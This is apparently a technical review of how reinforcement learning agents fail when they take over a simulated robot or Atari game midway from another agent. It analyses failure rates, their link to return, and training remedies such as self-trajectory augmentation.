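The simulator stops an episode as soon as the robot is too low, so the falls it counts might include stumbles from which the robot would have recovered. The return thresholds address this objection. If such recoveries were common, many trials that ended in a "fall" would have reached a normal return once the simulator let them continue, but few did. On SAC states, 32.5% of trials ended with less than 1,500 points, only slightly more than the 30.6% that ended with less than 500. These rates are a few percentage points below the 500-step rate, but the gap may not be due to recoveries. A robot that runs well for 300 steps and then falls has already earned about 1,700 points, so it counts as a success even at the 1,500-point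 threshold.

The choice of strangers changes the result more than either of these settings. Lan and colleagues trained another 40 SAC humanoids with random learning rates, batch sizes, network structures, training frequencies and weights on exploration, and used the best ten as strangers. The standard SAC agents failed from 16.6% of the states these strangers reached, compared with 38.0% when the strangers had the standard settings. TD3 agents' failure rate dropped from 83.9% to 55.8%.

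Changing the strangers' training settings can halve the failure rate of an unchanged test agent, though one might have expected more varied strangers to be harder to follow. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of the random settings produced worse policies that ran more slowly, and that a slow robot is easier to take over. That can't be the whole explanation, since PPO agents failed almost as often as before (79.5% instead of 83.9%) and SA-PPO agents did no better.

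### Why the robots fall

After watching the simulations, Lan and colleagues attributed the falls to the change from the stranger's posture to the test agent's own. An agent might make this change badly because it had practised only the small corrections that keep its own posture stable. Those same corrections could push the robot over when its body leans differently. Most falls come in the first 100 steps, when the change of posture would take place, which fits this explanation.

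No experiment isolated posture. Strangers also differ in speed, stride and step timing, and any of these could cause a fall. The result with random hyperparameters suggests that speed matters too. An experiment could separate these factors by changing the robot's upper-body posture at the same speed and point in the stride, or by slowing the robot down without altering its posture.

The other evidence is the t-SNE plot with its six separate clusters. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plot shows that the agents' states can be told apart, but not how far apart they are. If two agents ran almost the same way, except that one always held an arm slightly higher, their states could still form two clusters, and the difference might not matter for balance.

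The plot also can't show that separation causes failure. Lan and colleagues found the same separation on all four robots, including Ant, where SAC agents failed from fewer than 3% of strangers' states. On Humanoid, TD3 agents failed from 83.9% of SAC states, while SAC agents failed from only 33.6% of TD3 states. The distance between two sets of states is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot explain this difference. The agents must also differ in how well they recover from unfamiliar states. Self-trajectory augmentation restarts training episodes from the agent's own earlier states. Those states left many parts of the plot uncovered, yet agents trained this way still took over successfully from most of the strangers' states.

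The agents' own predictions are further evidence that the states were unfamiliar. A SAC agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow an action, with later rewards counting for less. On Humanoid, this estimate averaged 590 in the agents' own states. In other SAC agents' states, it averaged 305 before successful takeovers and 103 before failed ones. The estimate fell even when the agent went on to run normally, which suggests that it responds to unfamiliarity as well as to danger. On Hopper, the estimates gave almost no warning of failure. They averaged 363 in the agents' own states, 355 before successful takeovers and 337 before failed ones, although SAC agents there failed in about a third of trials.

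### Agent swaps and human starts in a video game

Five years before the relay evaluation, Witty and colleagues tested takeovers on Amidar, a game in which the player must avoid five enemies while crossing line segments. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the last four screen images as input and estimates the future reward of each possible move. It trained until its reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions.

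Witty and colleagues gave the agent control after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps of a game, and varied who had played until then. In the agent swaps, another trained agent had played. They used five agents: the standard agent, one that had begun each training episode with 50 random actions, and three with smaller networks. Each was tested on states supplied by the other four. For the human starts, four people played 30 games each. The researchers picked 75 stretches of play longer than 1,000 steps and took nine states from each, for a total of 675. In a further test, the agent played by itself, made 10 or 20 random moves, and then had to continue from the resulting state.

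Altering the board before the game began did more harm than the takeovers. The alterations were removing or shifting enemies, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, and putting the player at a random position. Episodes were consistently shorter on the altered boards, and the agent's estimates of its future reward were less accurate. The agent did worst on boards with filled segments or a random starting position, where it mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a single segment. The difficulty of these boards does not explain the failures, since agents trained on them earned 77% of the ordinary reward with filled segments and 90% with a random start.

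Witty and colleagues chart these results but don't put a number on the gap, so the evidence shows only that takeovers were the milder test. The agent still always overestimated its future reward after a takeover, as it did on the altered boards, while in ordinary play its errors were small and about as often too low as too high. From human starts, the standard agent earned little more than half as much as a similar network that had trained with 50 random actions at the start of each episode.

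These results don't translate into a takeover failure rate. An Amidar episode ends when an enemy catches the player, so good and bad games end the same way and can be distinguished only by their reward. A takeover may also be easier in this game than on a running robot, because the player has no balance to lose and can turn round at the next step. The agents in the swaps may have played alike too, since all were variants of one design. Witty and colleagues chose them believing that their policies would differ enough, but warn that such differences are hard to measure.

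They also point out a drawback of any test that uses another player's states. Such a state may differ from the agent's usual ones in several ways at once, such as the player's position, the enemies' positions and the segments already filled. When the agent does badly, the tester cannot tell which difference caused it. The altered boards avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. The humanoid test has the same drawback because posture and speed change together.

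### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A brief search for newer work found no independent replication of the relay evaluation, and no takeover failure rate for independently trained agents in recent robotics papers that pass control from one policy to another. The rates on the four robots are therefore still from 2023 and describe agents trained with the standard algorithms of that time. The newer papers are mostly about making a particular handover work, and they treat the state at handover as a problem for the designer to solve.

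In *LHM-Humanoid* (2025), a simulated human figure carries objects across a cluttered room. One policy puts the first object down and steps back, then another takes over without a reset to fetch the next object. At that point the figure may be crouching, leaning or facing away from its target, with its feet unevenly placed. To prepare the second policy, each of its training episodes begins with a complete run by the first, so it trains on the states in which the first policy actually ends. This prepares it to take over from that policy, but a different policy might stop in quite different positions.

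*Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) relies on a robust walking policy instead. After a kick, that policy resumes control of the robot in whatever state the kick left it, possibly on one leg and still moving. When the robot switches from walking to kicking, its kicks are less accurate the faster it is moving. This agrees with Lan and colleagues' suggestion that faster states are harder to take over, though the result concerns kick accuracy, not falls.

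A handover test can also keep the later controller fixed and compare the agents that act before it. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) does this with robot hands. Each policy grasps a parcel, and then a shared controller moves the hand along an expert's path, measured from where the policy left the hand. Because this path is the same for every policy, a dropped parcel suggests a poor grasp rather than poor planning afterwards. Failures are harder to attribute to the grasp when the hand inserts the parcel into a receptacle, because the outcome then also depends on how the parcel and receptacle make contact.

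*Track-and-Complete* (2026) comes closer to measuring where a takeover stops being possible. A humanoid follows a reference motion taken from a video of a person failing at a skill, such as a backflip or a jump onto a box. The researchers switch off the reference at a chosen moment, leave the policy to finish the movement alone, and plot success against the moment of release. Success stays high for some releases later than those the policy trained on, then drops sharply as the reference motion enters the failed part. The timing of the drop depends on the trained policy as well as the task, so one policy may be able to recover from a state that another cannot.

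The backflip also shows that counting only falls can miss failures. When the reference ended early, the robot jumped backwards and landed on its feet without completing the flip. The relay evaluation would have counted that as a pass because it only checks whether the robot stays up. This matters little for running robots, since the SAC humanoids that stayed up also ran well, but for tasks with a goal, a tester would need to record survival and success separately.

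The closest recent counterpart to a relay test is *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), in which a higher-level agent moves a robot's gripper into position and then calls a learned policy to do the manipulation. The policy coped well with changes of pose and scene near the starting poses it had trained on. The researchers also measured how far the gripper was from the policy's training trajectories at each first handover, and found that the agent mostly handed over in the region where the policy was reliable. In a rival system without an explicit boundary, the agent called the policy from the robot's initial pose in almost every episode, so the policy had to do the whole task, and it succeeded in 71.5% of those episodes. That figure is a success rate for complete runs, so it doesn't measure how well the policy does when it takes over midway.

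The agent in this system can choose when the handover happens, while a relay test draws states from the stranger's run whether or not they suit the test agent. A policy that often fails after a takeover in the relay test could therefore still work well in a system that hands over only near the policy's training states. The relay test's failure rate is more informative when nobody can choose the moment, as when a driver suddenly gives up control of a car.

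## Do agents with higher returns fail less often after a takeover?

Average return is often the only information available to someone choosing an agent. The relay evaluation shows that return does not determine how often an agent fails after a takeover. The evaluation gives some support to ranking algorithms by return to predict which produces safer agents, but almost no guidance on which of ten agents trained with the same algorithm is safest.

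### One return, many failure rates

Average return alone can't determine how often an agent fails after a takeover, because the failure rate also depends on which agent it takes over from. For the SAC humanoids, the rate ranged from 16.6% to 83.8%.

Agents with similar average returns can fail at very different rates, even when they take over from the same agents. On Walker2d, Lan and colleagues compared plain SAC agents with SAC agents that had also practised from their own earlier states. Their average returns were 5,717 and 5,736, a difference of 0.3%, and both groups almost never fell in ordinary episodes. When started from states reached by the same set of other SAC agents, the plain agents failed 26.9% of the time and the others failed 7.3% of the time.

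Part of the reason is how agents earn points. A humanoid earns 5,000 points for staying up through a full episode, and the rest of its return depends mainly on its speed. SAC agents earned about 650 points above that level and SA-PPO agents about 1,600. When agents rarely fall in ordinary episodes, differences in their returns mostly reflect how fast and efficiently they run.

### Ranking the four algorithms

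The table compares the average returns from an appendix in Lan and colleagues' paper with takeover failure rates averaged over the four types of stranger. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between high return and low failure. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | SA-PPO or ATLA-PPO | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
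| Humanoid | 5,646 (51%) | 5,011 (80%) | 5,173 (84%) | 6,614 (68%) | 0.6 |
| Walker2d | 5,716 (21%) | 5,588 (32%) | 4,185 (78%) | 3,637 (82%) | 1.0 |
| Hopper, as printed | 3,668 (30%) | 3,521 (32%) | 5,384 (63%) | 4,587 (40%) | −0.8 |
| Ant, as printed | 6,156 (2.6%) | 6,007 (9.1%) | 3,148 (3.7%) | 2,722 (3.8%) | 0.4 |

On Walker2d, ranking the agents by return gives the same order as ranking them by how rarely they fail after a takeover. On Humanoid, SA-PPO has by far the highest return but fails more often than SAC. On Hopper, the relationship seems to be the reverse of what one would hope for, since PPO has the highest return and fails most often.

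The Hopper figures for PPO and ATLA-PPO are almost certainly wrong, though. Most likely, each agent's Hopper and Ant figures were swapped. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues report that the PPO hoppers earned at most about 1,820 points in 500 steps from the states used in the test, or 3,640 in 1,000. Those states come from the better half of the agents' runs, so the true average should be lower than 3,640, but the printed figure is nearly 50% higher. The 3,148 points printed for PPO on Ant would fit much better. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which introduced ATLA-PPO, also supports a swap. It reports scores of 3,167 for PPO on Hopper, and 4,894 and 5,359 for two versions of ATLA-PPO on Ant.

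If they have, the rank correlation on Hopper changes from −0.8 to 0.8. On Ant it stays at 0.4, because SAC and TD3 still have the two highest returns. The average over the four robots rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so whether return looks like a poor or a fairly good guide to the safer algorithm depends on whether the appendix contains this error.

Even the corrected figures are weak evidence. Four algorithms can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a random ranking has a one in six chance of giving a correlation of 0.8 or more. Some of the rankings are also uncertain. TD3's average on Humanoid has a spread of 1,516 points, so one or two weak agents may have pulled it below PPO's. If TD3 ranked above PPO, the correlation on Humanoid would also be 0.8.

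Another problem is that the SAC and TD3 agents trained for longer, which may have both raised their returns and lowered their failure rates. Most of the agreement on Walker2d comes from the gap between these agents and those trained with the two PPO methods.

A comparison of SAC with TD3 avoids this problem and is not affected by the suspected error. SAC has the higher return and the lower average failure rate on all four robots, although on Hopper the failure rates differ by less than three percentage points. This is the best support in these data for choosing an algorithm by its return, but it doesn't show that a higher return makes takeovers safer. Lan and colleagues suggest that SAC fails less often because its training objective rewards varied actions. The resulting wider exploration could separately raise the return and lower the failure rate.

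The return of the agent that hands over also matters, but a higher return goes with more failures. When SAC humanoids failed after taking over from other SAC agents, those other agents earned 2,829 points by continuing from the same states, compared with 2,743 when the takeover succeeded. Lan and colleagues report these returns for twelve pairings of the algorithms that trained the two agents. The return of the agent handing over was higher for failed takeovers in eleven pairings and equal in the twelfth. Many of the gaps are small, but they fit the suggestion that fast runs are hard to take over. Takeovers within a group may therefore become no safer if every agent learns to run faster.

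### Agents trained by the same algorithm

A developer who has trained ten SAC agents can't tell from the published averages whether to keep the one with the highest return. The SAC humanoids have similar returns but fail at very different rates after a takeover. Their returns have a spread of about 4%, while their failure rates on one another's states average 38.0%, with a spread of 33.9 percentage points.

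Return and failure could still be correlated, since tiny differences in return could rank the agents correctly by failure rate. But such a correlation would be hard to use. If return accounted for the whole spread in failure, a difference of 7 points in return would correspond to a difference of one percentage point in failure rate. A tester who misjudged an agent's return by 1% would then misjudge its failure rate by about eight percentage points.

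The agents may also differ much less than 33.9 suggests. Lan and colleagues never define the number after their "±" signs, and its meaning changes from table to table. For one set of humanoids, the same failure rate appears as both 5.77 ± 23.3% and 5.77 ± 3.06%. The larger figure matches the standard deviation of single pass-or-fail trials at that failure rate. If the 33.9 is a spread between pairs of agents, as seems likely, it combines the test agent's skill, the stranger's difficulty and how well the two happen to match.

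The published averages fit two opposite cases. In the first, no SAC agent is better at takeovers than any other, and failure depends only on how well the two agents' gaits match. Single pairs could still differ by 33.9 points, but each agent's average over nine other agents would vary by only about $33.9/\sqrt{9} \approx 11$ points, all by chance. Return could not predict these differences, because no agent would be safer than the rest with a new set of agents. In the second case, a few agents fail after nearly every takeover and the others after almost none, and return might or might not identify the agents that fail.

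A list of agents, with each one's return and its failure rate after taking over from a fixed set of other agents, would settle the question. Lan and colleagues' agents form 16 suitable groups of ten, and their code is public, so repeating the experiment would require no new method. One group is too small, because a correlation among ten agents must exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pooling the 16 groups, while comparing each agent only with others in its group, would lower that threshold to about 0.16 if the agents can be treated as independent.

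Averages for whole algorithms can't replace figures for individual agents. More exploration could raise an algorithm's average return and lower its failure rate, even if the agents it trained that specialised most in a single gait earned the highest returns and failed most often after a takeover. A developer who relied on the averages and picked the agent with the highest return would then get the one most likely to fail.

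### Training for longer

Another way to hold the algorithm fixed is to compare one agent with earlier versions of itself. In a 2018 study of Amidar, Witty and colleagues saved copies of their standard agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions and compared them with the fully trained version. Longer training clearly raised reward in ordinary games, but the copies with less training did slightly better on altered boards.

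Witty and colleagues call this effect minimal. They measured it on the altered boards, not in the agent swaps, so it isn't evidence that longer training makes agents do worse after a takeover. It does show that the last improvements in ordinary reward may not always carry over to unfamiliar states. There is also no fixed trade-off between ordinary reward and performance in unfamiliar states, since an agent trained with 50 random actions at the start of each episode beat the standard agent in every condition.

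A change to SAC's memory also gave mixed results. SAC learns from stored experience and normally keeps the latest million steps. When Lan and colleagues let it keep all three million, its average return fell on both the Humanoid and Walker2d robots. Its failure rate on states reached by other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 34.1% on Humanoid but rose from 26.9% to 41.3% on Walker2d.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts performance on unfamiliar images

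Takeover research lacks model-by-model data, but image classification researchers have it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, on new images from each model's training source and on images from a different source. They plotted each model's accuracy on one set against its accuracy on the other. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points usually lay close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a later reproduction of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models.

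Most models did worse on the unfamiliar images, but they did worse by a predictable amount. Writing $a$ for accuracy on familiar images, $a'$ for accuracy on unfamiliar ones and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, the relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a') \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + b.$$

In a simplified theoretical model, Miller and colleagues prove that $b$ is close to zero and that $m$ depends on how much the change of source weakens the signal or increases the noise. With $m = 0.7$, the value in their simulation, a classifier that is right on 95% of familiar images should be right on about 87% of unfamiliar ones, and one that is right on 99% should reach about 95%. To find the line, somebody has to test several models on the unfamiliar images. After that, a new model's accuracy on familiar images predicts both its accuracy on unfamiliar ones and its rank among the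 models.

Longer training moved the models up along the same line, which is more encouraging than the Amidar result. But the line disappeared when Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. When random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variance, but this rose to 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same pattern as the photographs.

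### Equal scores, different behaviour

The closest counterpart to ten SAC agents with different random seeds is an experiment by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and varied only the seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Across the corruptions they examined, the data were consistent with no correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and on corrupted ones.

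D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. The test can't distinguish these models, so which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed. They contrast this with training data that reward a misleading shortcut, in which case every model should learn the shortcut and show the same defect.

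The humanoids are a good example of underspecification, because the reward does not specify how to hold the upper body, and different seeds led to different postures with almost the same return. But on Humanoid, every algorithm's average failure rate after a takeover was far above its failure rate on its own states, so the problem goes beyond variation between seeds. Choosing a better seed could help only if some seeds produce reliably safer agents, and the published averages do not show whether any do.

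The two image studies mostly cover different ranges of accuracy, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared weak models with strong ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose ordinary scores were almost identical. A relationship that is clear across a wide range of scores can disappear among models with similar scores, because small random differences outweigh it. The same may hold for takeovers. An agent with a return of 2,000 on Humanoid falls in most of its own runs, which is a good reason to expect it to fail after a takeover too, but the difference between returns of 5,500 and 5,800 may not predict which agent will fail less often.

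One reason to expect a weaker relationship for takeovers than for images is that each agent faces a different change. All the classifiers on one of Miller and colleagues' lines faced the same change, from one shared source of images to another, and their proof requires the direction of the change to be independent of the classifier being tested. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training states, so a posture reached by another agent may be close to the training states of one SAC agent and entirely new to the next. The proof therefore does not imply that the agents' results would fall on one line.

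Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and irrelevant input features can together be enough to make models with higher accuracy on familiar data less accurate on unfamiliar data. Their proof covers linear classifiers, and nobody appears to have looked at whether agents with higher returns similarly fail more often after a takeover.

### Tests since 2024

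Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) warn in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* that single average scores and smooth training curves can hide an agent's dependence on its experimental set-up. They recommend tracking performance over time as conditions change during the test. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no paper that reports both return and takeover failure for individual agents, so the 2023 figures remain the only ones that allow a comparison, and only between algorithms.

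*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compares ways of training language models to act in simulated households, search for answers and use software tools. The method that helped most in each setting tended to be the same on changed tasks as on familiar ones. This mildly supports choosing a training method by its score on familiar tasks, but each agent started its own attempt instead of taking over another agent's.

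*RAD* (2025) trains agents on recordings of a partly trained agent's experience, then starts them from states that a random policy reached. According to the paper, its proposed method copes with states missing from the training data. However, nothing guarantees that success is still possible from the random policy's states, so a failure from one of them may not reflect the agent's ability.

*CORE-RL* (2026) maps a policy's reliability instead of inferring it from one score. It adds noise of increasing strength to the policy's observations and actions, and records how reliable the policy is at each combination of noise levels. A similar map for takeovers would need to use states reached by other agents instead of noise, because resistance to noise did not protect the SA-PPO humanoids after a takeover.

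## What makes takeover failures rarer or more common?

Failure rates depend more on the task than on the algorithm. In the 2023 relay evaluation by Lan and colleagues, agents controlling the four-legged Ant failed on about 2% to 10% of stranger states, depending on which algorithms trained the two agents. On Humanoid the range was 34% to 96%. Even the worst combination on Ant failed less often than the best one on any other robot. Training also matters, since one change to it cut the SAC humanoids' failure rate on one another's states from 38.0% to 5.8% without lowering their average return.

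### Stability and the number of gaits

Ant's advantage is probably stability. If one foot lands in the wrong place, the other three still hold the body up, so the agent has time to switch to its own gait. A humanoid that makes the same mistake may already be falling before its next step.

The number of workable gaits probably also affects how often takeovers fail. If a robot can run in only a few ways, two independently trained agents will often run alike, and the states one hands over will be familiar to the other. A humanoid can run upright or leaning, with its arms out or tucked in, and each agent settles on its own combination. An agent taking over a humanoid is therefore likely to meet larger differences, and stability limits how large a difference it can survive.

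Results on the four robots suggest that stability matters more than the number of possible gaits. Hopper has only three powered joints and should allow few gaits, yet SAC agents failed from 24–33% of the states other agents reached. Ant has eight joints, more than Hopper or Walker2d, but its agents fail least. Humanoid has both problems, with 17 joints and poor balance.

The four robots compared here differ in many ways, and no experiment has varied one cause at a time. A tester could widen the humanoid's feet to make it steadier, or lock some of its joints to reduce the number of gaits, and then repeat the relay evaluation. The simulator also uses a different rule for ending episodes with each robot, which may account for part of the gap.

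*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) shows what such an experiment could look like for a related property, reversibility, which is whether a robot can get back out of the situations it gets into. The benchmark compares environments that have identical geometry and differ only in reversibility. As reversibility decreased, agents that had to learn without resets got permanently stuck, while agents that started afresh each episode kept learning. Task difficulty could not explain the difference, because the geometry was the same. The experiment concerns learning, but a fall after a takeover is irreversible in the same sense, because it ends the episode.

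### More exploration

An agent that explores more during training meets more of the states that another agent might hand over. Witty and colleagues (2018) trained Amidar agents that made 30 or 50 random moves at the start of each episode. The agent with 50 random moves earned nearly twice the standard agent's reward, both on the altered boards and after taking over from human players. When the experimenters shifted one of the enemies along its path, this agent did almost as well as one trained only on such boards. Some of the smaller networks also did better than the standard one, but random opening moves helped most.

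Exploration has to reach states that are both unfamiliar and recoverable. Random moves work in Amidar because the player usually survives them. But 50 random sets of torques would probably knock a humanoid robot over, and the agent would then practise from states from which no policy can recover.

Explore-Go, a training method that Weltevrede and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the fixed number of random moves with a separate exploration phase. Each episode begins with a random number of steps, between 0 and a maximum $K$, in which an exploring policy ignores the reward and looks for new states. The main agent then takes over to attempt the task. If it uses PPO, which has to learn from its own actions, it trains only on the steps after this switch. Every training episode therefore includes a kind of takeover, though from an explorer rather than another competent agent.

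Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go on new levels instead of takeovers. In a small grid where the background colour matched the correct move during training, PPO learned to rely on the colour and often failed when it changed. With Explore-Go, the agent practised different moves with each colour and did much better. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, Explore-Go appeared to help in three games, made no clear difference in eleven and may have done slight harm in two. They suspect that their explorer often failed to find interesting states.

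They also found that seeing more states can have a drawback. In their follow-up, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede and colleagues added a few random moves to the stored experience of a DQN agent in the Four Rooms maze. The agent did slightly better in new mazes, but its estimates of future reward became less accurate. The agent calculates a state's value from its estimates for later states and actions, so errors in the estimates for actions it has never tried spread back to earlier states. Explore-Go kept the estimates more accurate and further improved results in new mazes, because the agent played on from the unfamiliar states.

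This is promising for takeovers because other agents' states are among the reachable states, and Weltevrede and colleagues regard it as trivial that learning from more reachable states improves performance on them. The difficulty is reaching the right ones. Nobody appears to have tested Explore-Go in a relay evaluation.

Kaubek (2024), in *Investigation into the Effect of Replay Buffer Diversity on Generalizability*, tried using a second agent, trained to reach chosen positions, to move the main agent further from the usual start. The main agent then starts the task from there. Kaubek calls the results promising, but these tests also used new mazes, not takeovers.

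SAC explores in a different way. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how random the policy's choice of action is, and $\alpha$ sets how much this randomness is worth relative to reward. (The sum leaves out the discount on later rewards.) The entropy term discourages the agent from settling on a single action too early. In the relay evaluation, SAC had the lowest failure rate of the four algorithms in 14 of the 16 combinations of robot and stranger. Lan and colleagues suspect the entropy term, but they did not test agents with different values of $\alpha$. Their ten SAC strangers with random settings also had random values of $\alpha$, so running those ten as test agents would be a cheap first check.

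### Training against perturbed observations

The training that prepares SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO agents for perturbed observations does not reliably help after a takeover. Compared with ordinary PPO, it lowered the failure rate by 11 to 19 percentage points on Humanoid and by 20 to 26 points on Hopper. On Walker2d it raised the rate by 2 to 5 points, and on Ant it made almost no difference. Where it helped, the agents still failed in 37% to 77% of cases when starting from states reached by other agents.

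The mixed results make sense because the agents learn to respond similarly to small differences, whereas a takeover may require quite different actions. Steadier reactions could help a little, but they do not teach an agent to move the robot out of another agent's gait.

### Practising from other agents' states

Letting the agent practise takeovers is a more direct remedy. Lan and colleagues first trained between one and sixteen extra SAC agents and collected the states from the best 75% of their runs. They then trained a new SAC agent, which began about 90% of its episodes from a random one of these states and acted for up to 100 steps. Its other episodes began in the usual way and could last up to 1,000 steps.

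The new agent was given only the states that the other agents had reached, and had to find its own way to continue from them. Adding the other agents' recorded actions to its memory would have been simpler, but Lan and colleagues decided against this because most algorithms learn badly from actions that differ too much from their own.

The table gives failure rates in percent for different numbers of pretrained agents.

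| Robot, stranger's algorithm | Plain SAC | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0 | 55.7 | 41.5 | 24.0 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 33.6 | 40.0 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 7.29 | 7.81 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 48.8 | 59.3 | 41.5 | 30.6 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO | 83.8 | 90.8 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 26.9 | 28.6 | 20.0 | 8.95 | 8.14 | 6.10 |
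| Hopper, SAC | 32.6 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 8.64 | 4.01 | 4.35 |

Humanoids trained with one pretrained agent failed more often than those that had not practised takeovers at all. Lan and colleagues suggest that they overfitted to that agent's runs. This is plausible because nine restarts of 100 steps take almost as long as one full ordinary episode, so nearly half of the new agent's practice starts from the pretrained agent's posture. The new agent can learn a routine for getting from that posture to its own, which may make things worse when it starts from another agent's posture. With four or eight pretrained agents, no single routine works, so the new agent has to learn a more general way to recover.

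No experiment has tested this explanation, and part of the rise may be chance. The failure rate rose with all four groups of strangers, but the same test agents produced all four figures, so the figures are not independent evidence. On Walker2d the rate hardly changed with one pretrained agent, and on Hopper it fell.

On Humanoid, the benefit stops growing at about eight agents. Lan and colleagues think there are too many ways to run for even sixteen agents to cover. The remaining failures fit this idea. The pretrained agents were all trained with SAC, and practice with them helped least against SA-PPO strangers, which still caused failures 58% of the time. On Hopper, where sixteen agents may well cover nearly every workable way of hopping, the failure rate dropped to around 4% whichever algorithm had trained the stranger.

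The length of each practice run matters as well. With sixteen pretrained agents and SAC strangers, humanoids that practised for only 50 steps at a time failed from 30.4% of states, compared with 13.2% for 100 steps and 14.3% for 200. Many falls happen between 50 and 100 steps after the switch, and an agent whose practice stops at step 50 never experiences them. (The 16-agent figures for Walker2d and Hopper in the table match the 50-step runs. With 100 steps, the rates were 5.38% and 2.59%.)

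The main drawback is cost, because sixteen extra agents multiply the training time by 17.

### Value estimates as a warning

An agent could practise more efficiently if it could predict which states it was likely to fail from. SAC already computes a possible signal, its estimate of future reward (the Q value). For SAC humanoids that took over from other SAC agents, Lan and colleagues report an average estimate of 305 before successes, with a spread of 182, and 103 before failures, with a spread of 136. If both sets of estimates roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 81% of the time. The same calculation for Hopper gives 63%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

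A fixed alarm threshold would do worse than these percentages suggest, because the estimates also depend on which stranger agent the agent takes over from. On Humanoid, the estimate averaged 140 before successful takeovers from SA-PPO agents and 145 before failed takeovers from TD3 agents. A threshold that caught most failures after TD3 takeovers would also raise false alarms in many SA-PPO states.

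The estimates also underpredict reward after successful takeovers. In its own states, a SAC humanoid earns about 5.6 points per step. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, as is usual, that adds up to about 560, close to the average estimate of 590. After a successful takeover, the agent earned points at nearly the same rate, so the estimate should have been around 550 instead of 305.

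The agents that Witty and colleagues tested on Amidar made the opposite error and always overestimated their future reward in unfamiliar states. The algorithms may explain part of the difference. SAC learns from the lower of two estimates, whereas a DQN picks the move with the highest estimate and so tends to favour moves that it overrates.

The two results don't conflict, because a signal can rank states correctly and still give the wrong numbers. The SAC estimates were too low after successful takeovers, but on average they were even lower before failures, so they can help an agent decide what to practise. Someone who needs the probability of a fall would first have to compare the estimates with actual outcomes.

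It is unclear whether the Amidar agent's estimates could have ranked states in the same way. Witty and colleagues found that the agent overestimated most where it earned least. But this would happen even if it gave every state the same estimate, because a fixed estimate exceeds the actual reward by more when the reward is smaller.

A more useful sign was the distance between each test state and the states seen in training, measured in the last layer of the agent's network. The agent did worst on the boards that were furthest away. An outside tester could use this measure only with access to both the network and a record of its training.

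### Self-trajectory augmentation

Lan and colleagues used the ranking ability of Q values to replace the pretrained agents altogether. While an agent is learning, it passes through many ways of moving that it later abandons. Self-trajectory augmentation (STA) stores states from these earlier stages and makes the agent practise from them again. Each round of training works as follows:

1. With a probability of about 10%, the agent starts an ordinary episode of up to 1,000 steps.
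2. Otherwise, the method draws five candidates from the archive of old states, and the agent restarts from the one with the lowest Q value. This episode lasts up to 100 steps.
3. All the new experience goes into the agent's usual memory.
4. The method scores each new state by the reward the agent earned over the next 50 steps. States that score above a threshold go into the archive. The threshold moves so that about 75% of the latest states pass.
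5. The agent updates its policy and its Q values.

The score in step 4 is a quick test of whether a state is controllable. The return of the whole run would be a poor test, because a learning agent often tries a bad action late in a run that had been going well. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the method also excludes candidates whose old scores have become too low. The method then searches in step 2 for states that the agent once handled well but now rates poorly.

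The table compares the failure rates, in percent, of STA and simpler versions of the same idea. Only the agents in the last row had any contact with other agents during training.

| Training method | Humanoid, SAC strangers | Humanoid, SA-PPO strangers | Walker2d, SAC strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 38.0 | 83.8 | 26.9 |
| SAC that keeps all its experience | 34.1 | 80.1 | 41.3 |
| Restarts from a random old state | 19.7 | 64.2 | 20.1 |
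| Restarts from the lower Q value of two | 8.52 | 48.5 | 16.6 |
| Restarts from the lowest Q value of five | 5.77 | 25.2 | 9.62 |
| Restarts from 16 pretrained agents' states | 13.2 | 58.1 | 5.38 |

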